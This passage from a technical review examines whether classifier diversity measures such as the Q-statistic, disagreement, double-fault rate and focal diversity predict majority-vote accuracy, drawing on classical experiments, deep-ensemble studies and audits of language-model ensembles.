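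Greedy search can miss the best-scoring ensemble because it doesn't reconsider earlier choices. In the example, A, B and C tie for the most accurate classifier. If the search maximises disagreement and starts with A, it adds D and then C, and finds the highest-scoring ensemble. If it starts with B, it adds D and then A, and ends with a slightly lower score. More refined versions add a step called back-fitting, which revisits members already in the ensemble.

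Forward search makes it easy to compare diversity with accuracy as a criterion, because one can change the score and keep everything else the same. Both scores also take little compute. The right-or-wrong records used to build the matrix are enough to calculate the accuracy of a majority vote, at least if a vote counts as correct only when more than half the members are right. A diversity measure is therefore worth using here only if it leads to better ensembles.

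### Diversity compared with the accuracy of the vote

Ahmed made this comparison on 23 standard data sets. For each one, Ahmed used bagging to train a pool of 100 classifiers, either decision trees or small neural networks, and ran forward search to select 5, 15, 25 or 35 of them. The validation set was a third or a sixth the size of the training set. These choices gave 16 settings, with 20 runs on each data set. Ahmed then used a statistical test to check whether selecting by diversity gave significantly better or worse test accuracy than selecting by the validation accuracy of the ensemble's vote.

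Ahmed also tried selecting in two stages, first using the accuracy of the vote to discard roughly half of the surplus classifiers, then using a diversity measure to choose the final members from the rest. The table shows the number of settings in which each method did significantly better or worse than using the accuracy of the vote throughout.

| Measure | Diversity alone: better | Diversity alone: worse | Accuracy, then diversity: better | Accuracy, then diversity: worse |
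|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-statistic | 0 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Disagreement | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Double-fault rate | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

None of the three measures ever did better alone. The double-fault rate did worst alone but best as a second stage. For Q and disagreement, all the two-stage improvements came with decision trees and all the losses with neural networks.

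Individual entries in the table call for some caution. The Kohavi-Wolpert variance always ranks ensembles of the same size in the same order as disagreement, so forward search should choose the same members with either, apart from ties. But with decision trees, the variance did significantly worse than accuracy in all eight settings, while disagreement did so in only six. Ahmed reports which differences were significant but not how large they were, so an improvement in the table may be too small to matter in practice.

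A second experiment, on 37 data sets, used a weighted sum as the score:

accuracy of the vote + λ · diversity,

where λ was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. With the double-fault rate as the diversity measure, the sum did better than accuracy alone in 34 of 36 settings, and with disagreement it did better in 32. This is the strongest result in favour of diversity in Ahmed's work. But Ahmed deliberately chose training sets of a size that made the gap between good and bad ensembles as wide as possible, so the choice of members probably mattered more than it usually would.

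Ahmed's explanation is that diversity acts as a regulariser, which stops the search from fitting chance features of the validation data. This is plausible because the accuracy of a vote changes only when the majority on an input switches between right and wrong, so with few validation inputs many candidates tie or differ by one or two inputs. A pairwise measure also reflects how close the vote was on the other inputs.

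If that were the whole explanation, diversity should help most when validation data are scarce, so a third experiment tested the weighted sum with only ten labelled validation inputs per class. With the double-fault rate, the sum did better than accuracy alone in 8 of 12 settings on real data, but on artificial data it did better in only 2 of 12 and worse in 9. With disagreement, no difference was significant. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the data as well as the size of the validation set.

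Other researchers have also combined diversity with accuracy. Ko defined "compound diversity functions", which join a diversity measure with the performance of each classifier, and found that most of them worked better than traditional diversity measures. Ferreira and colleagues' DivP method merges the matrices for disagreement, Q, error correlation, kappa and double-fault into one. It uses the merged matrix to generate candidate ensembles, then selects the one with the lowest error on the validation data.

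Automated machine learning software often selects ensemble members without using a diversity measure. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) describes the standard technique, which Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2004. It is a forward search that adds whichever model most improves the ensemble's validation performance, and it may add the same model repeatedly to give it more weight. Auto-Sklearn, a widely used program, applies it to the 50 models with the best validation scores. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) used the same technique to build ensembles from pools of 300 models on 104 data sets. The paper mentions diversity only when describing the pool.

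### Choosing members for each input

The methods described so far choose one ensemble and use it for every input. Other methods choose members separately for each input, because a classifier may be reliable on some kinds of input and not on others. DES-KNN, a well-known example, finds the validation inputs most similar to the new one and ranks the classifiers by their accuracy on them. It keeps the most accurate classifiers, selects the most diverse subset of those, and takes that subset's majority vote.

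Because accuracy comes first, a classifier like D would rarely reach the diversity stage, except on inputs similar to those it handles well. However, the diversity score is calculated from very few inputs. If there are seven neighbours and two classifiers each err on one, Q is 1 when they err on the same neighbour and −1 when they err on different ones. If either classifier makes no errors on the neighbours, Q is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Disagreement and the double-fault rate are always defined, but with seven neighbours they can only change in steps of one seventh.

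### Focal diversity for language models

Interest in selecting members revived with large language models, because many are available and each one adds to the cost of every query. Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-TOPLA*, proposed a measure called focal diversity for this purpose. It treats each member in turn as the "focal" model and considers only the validation inputs on which that model fails. If *p*_*j* is the share of these inputs on which exactly *j* of the *S* members fail, then

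- P(1) = sum of (*j*/*S*) · *p*_*j*, the probability that a randomly chosen member fails
- P(2) = sum of *j*(*j* − 1)/(*S*(*S* − 1)) · *p*_*j*, the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail
- focal score = 1 − P(2)/P(1).

Focal diversity is the mean of the focal scores. It is 1 if no two members ever fail together and 0 if they always do.

Among the four classifiers above, A, C and D have the highest focal diversity at 0.613, followed by A, B and C at 0.611, A, B and D at 0.536, and B, C and D at 0.354. Disagreement and Q also rank A, C and D first, although that ensemble is inaccurate. Each focal score is a ratio within one model's failures, so D's 40 failures count no more than A's ten. D has the highest focal score in the ensemble, 0.71, because it makes 24 of its errors alone.

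Tekin and colleagues can avoid this problem by scoring candidates with a weighted sum of focal diversity and the ensemble's validation accuracy. With equal weights, the ensemble of A, B and C scores 0.76 and the ensemble of A, C and D scores 0.73, so the method selects the more accurate one. For tasks such as summarisation, where accuracy isn't defined, they use focal diversity alone.

They search the candidates with a genetic algorithm, which represents each ensemble as a string of ones and zeros showing which models it includes, and repeatedly recombines and alters the best-scoring strings. With 15 models, this search took 42 seconds, while scoring every candidate took 509 seconds. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar search to models that process images and text, and reports that it takes less than a minute for a pool of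 20.

From a pool of eight language models, LLM-TOPLA selected three for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and three for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The ensembles answered 72.8% of the MMLU questions and 79.0% of the GSM8k problems correctly. The best single model scored 70.5% and 71.2%, and a majority vote of all eight scored 68.1% and 72.3%.

These gains do not show that selecting by diversity works. LLM-TOPLA replaces the majority vote with a small neural network that learns how to weigh the models' answers, so part of the improvement over the vote comes from that network. A fairer comparison uses the learned combination for both the selected models and the full pool. The selected models did better on MMLU and GSM8k, and about as well on two text-generation tasks. But on both MMLU and GSM8k, the three selected models were the three with the highest individual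 accuracy, so choosing by accuracy alone would have produced the same ensembles.

*Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) selected ensembles of image classifiers by keeping every candidate whose focal diversity was above the average. This found over 95% of the high-quality ensembles. However, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only 42% of the candidates kept by a disagreement-based focal measure were of high quality. The paper proposed a more elaborate pruning method to address this. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives focal diversity to a learning system that decides which language models to combine.

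### A direct comparison on language models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, compared several ways of choosing ensemble members from a pool of 12 language models from 2024 and 2025. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 statements for the models to judge true or false, then used 80% of the statements to choose the members and 20% to test them.

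One method took the most accurate models. Another added models one at a time, rewarding each for how informative its answers were about the correct answer and penalising it for how much they overlapped with the answers of models already chosen. This second method selects for diversity, although it doesn't use any of the three pairwise measures. It has the same weakness as kappa pruning, since two accurate models are often both right and their answers must therefore overlap a great deal. It started with the best model, which was right on 83% of the statements, then added two that were right on only 66% and 67%.

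Turkmen and colleagues proposed the third method, which chooses the model that adds the most information about the correct answer, given the answers already available. This corrects the penalty for overlap by accounting for how the models' errors are related. The method also began with the most accurate model, but then added strong models from different developers.

With five members, the third method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the most accurate models, or about 12 fewer errors on each test set of roughly 1,670 statements. The method that penalised overlap levelled off at about 17.3%. On MMLU questions with six members, the error rate was 14.1% for the third method and 14.9% for the most accurate models.

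For each pattern of true and false answers, these ensembles all gave the verdict that had most often been correct for that pattern in the first 80% of the data, rather than taking a majority vote. Unlike a majority vote, such a rule can learn, for example, that agreement among models from one developer is weak evidence. The best members for one rule may therefore not be the best for the other.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that, under this kind of rule, choosing the most accurate models is optimal if errors are independent and equally likely for true and false statements. Choosing by accuracy alone is suboptimal only because real models share errors. On the medical questions, errors were much more strongly correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, and choosing by accuracy alone selected four OpenAI models in a row.

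## Did higher diversity go with a more accurate vote in the classical experiments?

Choosing members by a diversity score makes sense only if ensembles with better scores tend to make better decisions. For one kind of ensemble, theory supports this. In the 1990s Tumer and Ghosh studied members that output probabilities, which the system then averages. They derived a formula for the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. Kuncheva and Whitaker give it as

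excess error of the average = excess error of one member · (1 + δ(*L* − 1)) / *L*,

where δ is the correlation between the members' outputs. With ten uncorrelated members, the excess error falls to a tenth. With perfectly correlated members, it doesn't fall at all.

This formula applies to averaged probabilities and assumes equally accurate members, among other simplifications. Kuncheva and Whitaker ran four experiments to test whether diversity also helps a majority vote. In most of them, they compared diversity with the voting gain, the accuracy of the majority vote minus that of the best single member.

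### From simulated ensembles to real ones

The first experiment used simulated classifiers, each represented by a record of right and wrong answers on 1,000 imaginary inputs. The ensembles had three, five or nine members, each right about 60% or 70% of the time. Within an ensemble, every pair had roughly the same Q. Kuncheva and Whitaker then sampled the ensembles so that the average Qs covered the available range fairly evenly.

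All ten diversity measures correlated strongly with the gain from voting, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value. Ensembles with a negative Q gained more than those with independent errors. Voting makes no difference when the members are identical. The worst ensembles had members whose errors were positively related but not identical, and some of these ensembles were less accurate than their best member.

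Kuncheva and Whitaker warned that the even spread of Q had helped produce these high correlations. If the program had generated records at random, most values of Q would have been close to 0, and the relationship might not have shown up.

Their second experiment covered all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 inputs. The members were still equally accurate, but the pairs within an ensemble could now have very different Qs. The rank correlation between Q and the voting gain weakened to −0.51. One of these ensembles is the earlier example with an average Q of −0.16, where the vote is right on only 17 inputs, one fewer than each member. Diversity above a certain threshold still guaranteed a gain, but the threshold differed between measures.

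The third experiment used real measurements of breast tumours from 569 patients. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten features among three classifiers, using every possible 4-4-2 and 4-3-3 split. They trained linear and quadratic classifiers on half the patients and tested them on the other half, for a total of 14,700 ensembles.

The table shows the rank correlations with voting gain in these three experiments. If diversity helps, the correlation should be positive for disagreement and negative for Q and the double-fault rate.

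| Ensembles | Members equally accurate? | Pairs equally dependent? | Q | Disagreement | Double-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Approximately | Approximately | −0.94 or stronger | 0.94 or stronger | −0.94 or stronger |
| All 563 patterns | Yes | No | −0.51 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| Breast-tumour data | No | No | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the correlations on the tumour data were too low to be useful for prediction. The correlation for the double-fault rate had the wrong sign, since ensembles with more joint errors tended to gain slightly more from voting. The results were no better for seven other ways of combining the classifiers' outputs, such as averaging their probabilities.

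The vote's effect on accuracy was also small, ranging from a loss of roughly 6 percentage points to a gain of roughly 4. With about 285 patients in the test half, one percentage point is about three patients, so chance could account for much of the variation. Kuncheva and Whitaker suggested that diversity measures may not detect such small changes. They found this discouraging, because practical problems are likely to involve changes of this size.

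### Bagging and random classifiers

Kuncheva and Whitaker's fourth experiment used nine-member ensembles and two data sets, one of speech sounds and one of artificial points in three classes. They built some ensembles by bagging, with either linear classifiers or small neural networks. For others, they gave linear classifiers random coefficients and kept any that did better on the training data than always choosing the most common label. They built 500 ensembles of each kind on each data set.

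Here they compared diversity with the accuracy of the combined decision instead of the voting gain. Averaged over all measures and combination methods, the correlations were between 0.08 and 0.30. The double-fault rate had the strongest correlations on the speech data. Its correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote was −0.43 for bagged linear classifiers, −0.54 for random classifiers and −0.95 for bagged neural networks.

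The figure of −0.95 may have little to do with diversity. The double-fault rate equals the mean error rate minus half the disagreement, so if disagreement varies little from one ensemble to the next, the double-fault rate mostly reflects the members' accuracy, and accurate members usually produce an accurate vote.

Kuncheva and Whitaker also plotted Q against the members' mean accuracy and marked the ensembles whose votes were much better or worse than that mean. At a given mean accuracy, a lower Q did not go with a better vote, and less accurate members did not form more diverse ensembles, though the researchers had expected both. The second result differed from an earlier finding by Dietterich, who compared individual pairs of classifiers using kappa.

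Despite these results, Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q. None of the ten measures had proved clearly best at predicting gains, so they chose on other grounds, and their recommendation is not evidence that a low Q predicts an accurate vote. Q is easy to calculate and is 0 for independent errors. The error correlation and kappa are also 0 for independent errors, but their lowest possible values depend on how many members the ensemble has and how accurate those members are. Kuncheva, Whitaker and their colleagues had also derived a formal relationship between Q and the limits on a majority vote's accuracy.

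They still thought the general reasons for building diverse classifiers were sound, but that no one had yet solved the problem of measuring diversity usefully. They also suggested that AdaBoost might show a stronger relationship between diversity and accuracy, because it tends to produce members that vary more in accuracy but complement each other well.

### An accurate vote or a large gain

Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, used the same design on the tumour data but compared diversity with the accuracy of the vote. They repeated the test with 560 ensembles trained to detect diabetes from eight features.

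Their results help explain why the double-fault rate had the wrong sign. The table adds two measures that score the whole ensemble at once. Difficulty is the variance across inputs in the share of members that are right, so a lower value means more diversity. Coincident failure diversity is an average score over the inputs that at least one member gets wrong. Each input's score ranges from 1, if only one member is wrong, to 0, if all are.

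| Measure | Voting gain, tumour data | Vote accuracy, tumour data | Vote accuracy, diabetes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Disagreement | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Double-fault rate | 0.18 | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| Difficulty | 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| Coincident failure diversity | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker used rank correlations for the gains, and Shipp and Kuncheva used ordinary correlations for accuracy, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the correlations for the double-fault rate and the difficulty measure change sign, and that difference is too large to dismiss. Both measures tend to be low when the members are accurate, in which case the vote is usually accurate too, but the best member is harder to beat.

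The double-fault rate therefore gives some guidance to an engineer who is choosing between finished ensembles and wants an accurate vote. But a low rate could mislead an engineer deciding whether to build an ensemble at all, because that decision depends on how much the vote improves on the best member.

Only the double-fault rate and difficulty had correlations above 0.3 in absolute value with vote accuracy on both data sets. Shipp and Kuncheva suggested that these two may do better because they don't measure diversity alone. They concluded that it makes more sense to calculate the accuracy of the chosen combination method directly than to predict it from diversity.

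They also tried an imaginary rule that counts an input as correct if at least one member is right. Every diversity measure correlated more strongly with this rule's accuracy than with the accuracy of any real combination method. No real system can follow the rule, because that would require knowing which member is right.

*A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (2020) cites extensive experiments to dispute the view that single diversity measures have no clear link with ensemble accuracy. The double-fault results are compatible with such a link. However, a measure can predict the vote's accuracy without predicting whether the vote beats the best member.

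### The best and worst error patterns

The accuracy of a majority vote can vary widely even when the accuracy of its members is fixed. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed all 28 patterns in which three classifiers can each be right on 6 of 10 inputs. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the vote would be right 64.8% of the time. Across the 28 patterns, its accuracy ranges from 40% to 90%. It is above 64.8% in 12 patterns, equal to the members' own 60% in 11, and below 60% in five.

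In the best pattern, exactly two members are right on each of nine inputs, and all three are wrong on the tenth. Each correct decision uses only the two correct votes it needs, and there are no correct votes on the input that the vote gets wrong. In the worst pattern, all three members are right on four inputs, and exactly one is right on each of the other six. The vote gets all six wrong, so the six correct votes on those inputs have no effect.

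The same reasoning gives limits for any odd number of members *L* with mean error rate *e*. A wrong decision requires at least (*L* + 1)/2 wrong votes, and a correct one requires at least (*L* + 1)/2 correct votes. Therefore

highest possible vote error = *e* · 2*L* / (*L* + 1)

lowest possible vote error = *e* − (1 − *e*) · (*L* − 1) / (*L* + 1), or 0 if this is negative.

The first formula holds as long as it gives a value of at most 1. For three members that each err on 10% of inputs, the vote can err on between 0% and 15%. With more members the upper limit rises towards 20%, so a majority vote can err considerably more often than any of its members, but never more than twice as often as they do on average.

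Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found that the greatest improvement in majority vote accuracy requires the same negative dependence between every pair of classifiers. In the best of the 28 patterns, Q is −0.5 for all three pairs.

A sufficiently negative Q can guarantee a better vote than independent errors would give. For this guarantee, in the patterns that Kuncheva and colleagues listed for 10, 20 and 30 inputs, the average Q had to be about −0.4 or lower when the members were right 60% of the time, and −1 when they were right 90% of the time. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, considered negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems. If so, real ensembles will seldom have a Q low enough to guarantee a better vote.

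### Identical pairwise scores, different votes

Outside that region, even knowing the full results for every pair may not determine how accurate the vote is. In three of the 28 patterns, every pair has the same two-by-two table: both members are right on four inputs, only one is right on four, and both are wrong on two. Every pair in these three ensembles therefore has a Q of 0.33, a disagreement of 0.40 and a double-fault rate of 0.20, but the ensembles' votes are right on 4, 6 and 8 of the 10 inputs.

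| Inputs with all three members right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Vote right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

No statistic calculated from the two-by-two tables can distinguish these ensembles. They differ in how the joint errors are distributed. An input that exactly two members get wrong counts as one joint error and an input that all three get wrong counts as three, but either produces only one wrong vote. For three members, therefore,

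vote error = 3 · average double-fault rate − 2 · share of inputs that all three get wrong.

The first term is 3 · 0.20 = 0.60 throughout the table. The second term subtracts 0, 0.20 or 0.40, which leaves vote errors of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. At a fixed double-fault rate, the vote is therefore more accurate when more of the joint errors fall on inputs that every classifier gets wrong.

Coincident failure diversity uses the number of members that fail on each input, so it can distinguish the three ensembles. Its values, 0.50, 0.64 and 0.75, are in the same order as the accuracy of the votes. This may be why it did better than the pairwise measures over the 563 patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

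Kuncheva and Whitaker attributed the weaker relationship in their second experiment to unequal dependence between pairs, but in this example all the pairs are equally dependent and the vote's accuracy still ranges from 40% to 80%. The close relationship in their simulation was therefore probably due partly to the kinds of records the program happened to generate.

### Why spreading errors evenly isn't enough

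Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, explained the weak results by rewriting six measures, including disagreement and the double-fault rate but not Q. Suppose that *l* of an ensemble's *L* members are wrong on an input. Then *l*(*L* − *l*) pairs disagree on it, and *l*(*l* − 1)/2 pairs are both wrong. Adding these up over all N inputs gives

average disagreement = 2 · sum of *l*(*L* − *l*) / (N · *L*(*L* − 1))

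average double-fault rate = sum of *l*(*l* − 1) / (N · *L*(*L* − 1)).

The members' mean accuracy fixes the sum of *l*, so at a given accuracy all six measures depend only on the sum of *l*². The sum of squares is smallest, and diversity greatest, when the same number of members err on every input. Tang and colleagues call this the uniformity condition. Real ensembles usually can't meet it exactly. For example, if seven members are each right 60% of the time, 2.8 of them would have to be wrong on every input, but the number wrong must be whole.

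If an ensemble met the condition, it would also have the largest possible minimum margin. The margin on an input is the share of members that are right minus the share that are wrong, and the minimum margin is the lowest value over the training data. Schapire and colleagues had proved that larger margins on the training data lower the upper bound on an ensemble's error on new data.

When diversity is below its maximum, however, more of it can come with a smaller minimum margin. Suppose nine members label four inputs and make eight errors in all. In one ensemble, the numbers of wrong members on the four inputs are 4, 4, 0 and 0. In another, they are 5, 1, 1 and 1. The second ensemble has a smaller sum of squared error counts (28 compared with 32), higher disagreement (0.31 compared with 0.28) and a lower double-fault rate (0.07 compared with 0.08). But its vote fails on the first input, where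 five of its nine members are wrong, while the less diverse ensemble's vote is right on all four inputs.

Tang and colleagues generated 10,000 random records with a mean accuracy of 70% and found a positive but irregular relationship between diversity and the minimum margin. A larger minimum margin does not always go with a more accurate vote. Of the three ensembles with identical two-by-two tables, the one with the most accurate vote has a minimum margin of −1, because all three members are wrong on two inputs, while the one with the least accurate vote has a minimum margin of −0.33.

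They also tested selection by diversity on 11 real and artificial data sets. From a pool of 300 support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate labels by a wide boundary, they chose 150 by greedy forward search. The search started with the classifier that had the lowest training error and, at each step, added the one that gave the best diversity score. The resulting ensembles outperformed a single support vector machine on only two data sets. On heart-disease data, the error rate was 26.2% for the ensemble chosen by disagreement, 16.5% for the one chosen by the double-fault rate, and 16.4% for the single classifier. Selection by the double-fault rate did better than selection by disagreement on 10 of the 11 data sets.

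This was a harsh test of diversity, because accuracy played no direct part in selecting members after the first, and the ensemble had to include half the pool. Tang and colleagues also measured diversity on the training data, which can hide differences between classifiers, as Ho had noted for decision trees. They still considered diversity measures useful for generating a varied pool and showing how its members are related, but not precise enough for choosing the final members.

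### Good and bad diversity

When an ensemble averages numerical predictions, diversity always helps in one specific sense. The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from the average. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result in 1995. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, looked for an equivalent for majority votes between two labels and found that it needs two diversity terms with opposite signs:

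vote error = mean member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of members that are wrong on each input the vote gets right, added up over those inputs and divided by the total number of inputs. Bad diversity is calculated in the same way from the share of members that are right on each input the vote gets wrong.

An ensemble of three shows why the equation holds. If one member is wrong on an input, the other two overrule its mistake. The mean member error is 1/3 and the vote error is 0, so we subtract 1/3 from the mean to get the vote error. If two members are wrong, they overrule the correct one. The mean member error is then 2/3 and the vote error is 1, so we add 1/3.

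The equation explains why the ensemble of A, C and D had the highest disagreement of the four candidates in the earlier selection example but the least accurate vote:

| Ensemble | Mean member error | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.053 | 0.160 |
| A, B, C | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

In the ensemble of A, C and D, the majority overrules a lone mistake on 28 of the 100 inputs and a lone correct answer on 16. This makes the vote 0.040 more accurate than the average member, which is too small a gain to make up for D's many errors. In the ensemble of A, B and C, the majority overrules ten lone mistakes and ten lone correct answers, so the vote is no more accurate than the average member.

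Disagreement can't show this difference because it counts good and bad diversity in the same way, while the effect on the vote depends on good diversity minus bad diversity. For three members, average disagreement is exactly twice the sum of the two, or 0.293 for A, C and D and 0.133 for A, B and C.

Brown and Kuncheva also measured good and bad diversity in a simulation with random linear classifiers and a checkerboard of two labels. For each ensemble size from 1 to 1,001, they drew 50 ensembles from a pool of classifiers only slightly better than chance, then repeated this with a more accurate pool. Good and bad diversity varied widely between ensembles of three members, but much less between ensembles of 1,001. Voting reduced error further below the members' mean error with the weaker pool, but the more accurate pool still produced more accurate votes.

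Brown and Kuncheva found it difficult to recommend a way to use the equation in an algorithm for building ensembles. Calculating either diversity term requires knowing which inputs the vote gets right, and anyone who knows that can calculate the vote's accuracy directly.

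## Do the measures predict the gain from voting in deep networks and language models?

The classical experiments mostly used small classifiers of modest accuracy. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable units, are often large enough to label every training example correctly. Engineers usually build ensembles of them by training the same design several times from different random starting values, so the members tend to be about equally accurate. Ensembles of language models usually combine models from different developers, so some members tend to be much better than others.

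Whether voting counts as a gain can depend on whether the vote is compared with the average member or the best one. A vote that beats the average member will usually beat the best one too if all members are about equally accurate, but if their accuracy varies more, it can easily beat the average member without beating the best.

### Disagreement relative to error

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, compared the vote with the average member. They defined two ratios:

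relative improvement = (mean member error − vote error) / mean member error

disagreement-error ratio = average disagreement / mean member error.

Disagreement here compares the members' labels, not their right-or-wrong records.

They proved that the second ratio limits the first, provided that the ensemble meets a condition they call competence. Roughly, inputs on which slightly less than half the members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which slightly more than half are wrong, and the same must hold for any wider band around one half. A competent ensemble's vote is never worse than its average member. For *K* labels, the relative improvement is at most the disagreement-error ratio, and at least

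(2(*K* − 1)/*K*) · disagreement-error ratio − (3*K* − 4)/*K*.

With two labels, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. Given the identity between error, disagreement and the double-fault rate, this means that the vote of a large competent ensemble has an error rate at most twice its members' average double-fault rate. By the same identity, the ratio is below 1 when two members share more than half their errors on average. Classifiers A and B from the first two sections, which make 100 errors each and share 40 of them, have a ratio of 1.2.

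Theisen and colleagues then compared the two ratios in eight settings, including image classifiers, random forests and simpler models. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of them and about 0.8 in the other two, which both used a data set about thyroid disease. These correlations are much stronger than those Kuncheva and Whitaker found on real data, probably in part because the ensembles within each setting ranged from very small models to very large ones, so the disagreement-error ratio varied widely. The gain is also easier to predict when the vote is compared with the average member instead of the best one.

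The ratio still doesn't determine the improvement. The three ensembles with identical two-by-two tables in the previous section have the same ratio, but their relative improvements are −50%, 0 and 50%. Requiring competence rules out only the first. The slope of the relationship also differed between kinds of classifier trained on the same data, so an engineer would have to refit it for each kind before forecasting a gain.

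In the experiments with ensembles of five image-recognition networks, the ratio fell below 1 only when every network had fitted its training data perfectly, and voting improved these ensembles much less than the others. Ensembles of 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, had a ratio below 1 on all seven tasks tested, and voting improved them little. Random forests were an exception because a decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data, so adding capacity beyond that point does not make the trees more alike.

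### Why training for diversity can backfire

If large networks are too similar, one could train them to differ. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried this with nearly 600 ensembles. Their ensembles average the members' probabilities, and they scored predictions by a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. They defined diversity as the amount by which averaging reduces this loss:

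ensemble loss = mean member loss − diversity.

More diversity therefore helps if the members' own losses stay the same. Abe and colleagues varied diversity by changing the training objective to reward or penalise differences between members. Rewarding differences improved ensembles of small networks, as the classical view predicts, but made ensembles of larger networks worse, because the members' own losses rose by more than the added diversity made up for. Penalising differences did not harm the ensembles of larger networks and sometimes improved them.

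Their main explanation is that encouraging members to differ heavily affects predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose that two members both give the correct label a probability of 0.99. If one drops to 0.80, diversity rises by about 0.006 but the mean member loss rises by about 0.107, so the ensemble's loss rises on an input that needed no correction.

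Ensembles can also be made more diverse without making their members less accurate, for example by combining networks of different designs. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks and found that ensembles of mixed designs did slightly better than those of a single design. Using more powerful networks helped much more, even though those networks were less diverse. With decision trees, by contrast, the best ensembles were the most diverse.

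Average loss can improve even if many ensemble members share the remaining errors. These results can therefore guide the building of accurate ensembles, but they do not show that joint errors are harmless.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, put the trade-off in more general terms. For several common losses they proved that

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

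When a model is trained on different samples of data, its predictions cluster around a central prediction. Bias is the loss of that central prediction, and variance is how far the predictions scatter around it. The equation extends Krogh and Vedelsby's result for squared error to other losses, although each loss requires its own rule for combining the members. Wood and colleagues concluded that engineers should manage bias, variance and diversity together rather than simply maximise diversity, since a change in training can affect all three.

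No such equation holds for the loss that counts wrong labels, which is the one that matters for a majority vote. For that loss, the effect of diversity depends on the correct labels. Brown and Kuncheva had already shown this for cases with only two possible labels, by splitting diversity into good and bad.

### An audit of 31,900 language-model ensembles

In a July 2026 audit, Donghwan Kim studied Kuncheva and Whitaker's question in language models, measuring how much voting gained over an ensemble's best member. Thirty models answered 500 randomly chosen questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their accuracy ranged from 49% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for Qwen3.6 Plus. Kim kept the 356 questions on which every model gave a readable answer, then formed every possible ensemble of two, three or four models, 31,900 in all.

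The vote counted as right only if more than half the members were right. An ensemble of two therefore cannot beat its better member. Ensembles of four are at a disadvantage because a two-two split counts as wrong, and none of them beat their best member. The 4,060 ensembles of three are the most informative, and the vote beat the best member in 9.98% of them, or about 405.

That comparison is a strict test of the vote, because the member with the highest score usually leads partly by luck. When Kim chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in only 18.7% of ensembles of three. In every ensemble, at least one other member was right on some questions that the best member got wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between the members' answers would always have beaten the best member.

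The audit covered five measures but not the Q-statistic, error correlation or kappa, so it is only indirect evidence about Q. Those three come from the same two-by-two table and correlate strongly with one another. The table shows rank correlations with the voting gain for four of the five measures, over ensembles of three models. Error overlap is the number of inputs that both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong, and focal diversity is the measure from LLM-TOPLA. If diversity helps, the correlation should be positive for disagreement and focal diversity and negative for the other two.

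| Measure | No control | Controlling for the best member's accuracy | Controlling for best and mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | −0.67 | −0.74 | 0.29 |
| Focal diversity | −0.54 | −0.53 | 0.05 |
| Error overlap | 0.54 | 0.53 | −0.23 |
| Double-fault rate | −0.45 | −0.82 | −0.43 |

Without controls, three of the four measures have the wrong sign. A reader who took the first column literally would choose models that agree and make the same mistakes.

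### Why the correlation with disagreement changes sign

Weak models produce both high disagreement and a low voting gain. If three models are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their average disagreement is 0.26 and their vote is right 94% of the time, a gain of 9 percentage points. Replacing two of them with models that are right 60% of the time, again with independent errors, raises disagreement to 0.45. But the vote is then right only 77% of the time, 8 points below the best member, because the two weak models often outvote the strong one. Since errors are independent in both ensembles, the second has higher disagreement only because its members make more mistakes.

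Kim's pool contains many ensembles of the second kind. The best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy together account for 92% of the variation in ranks for disagreement, 86% for the double-fault rate and 45% for focal diversity.

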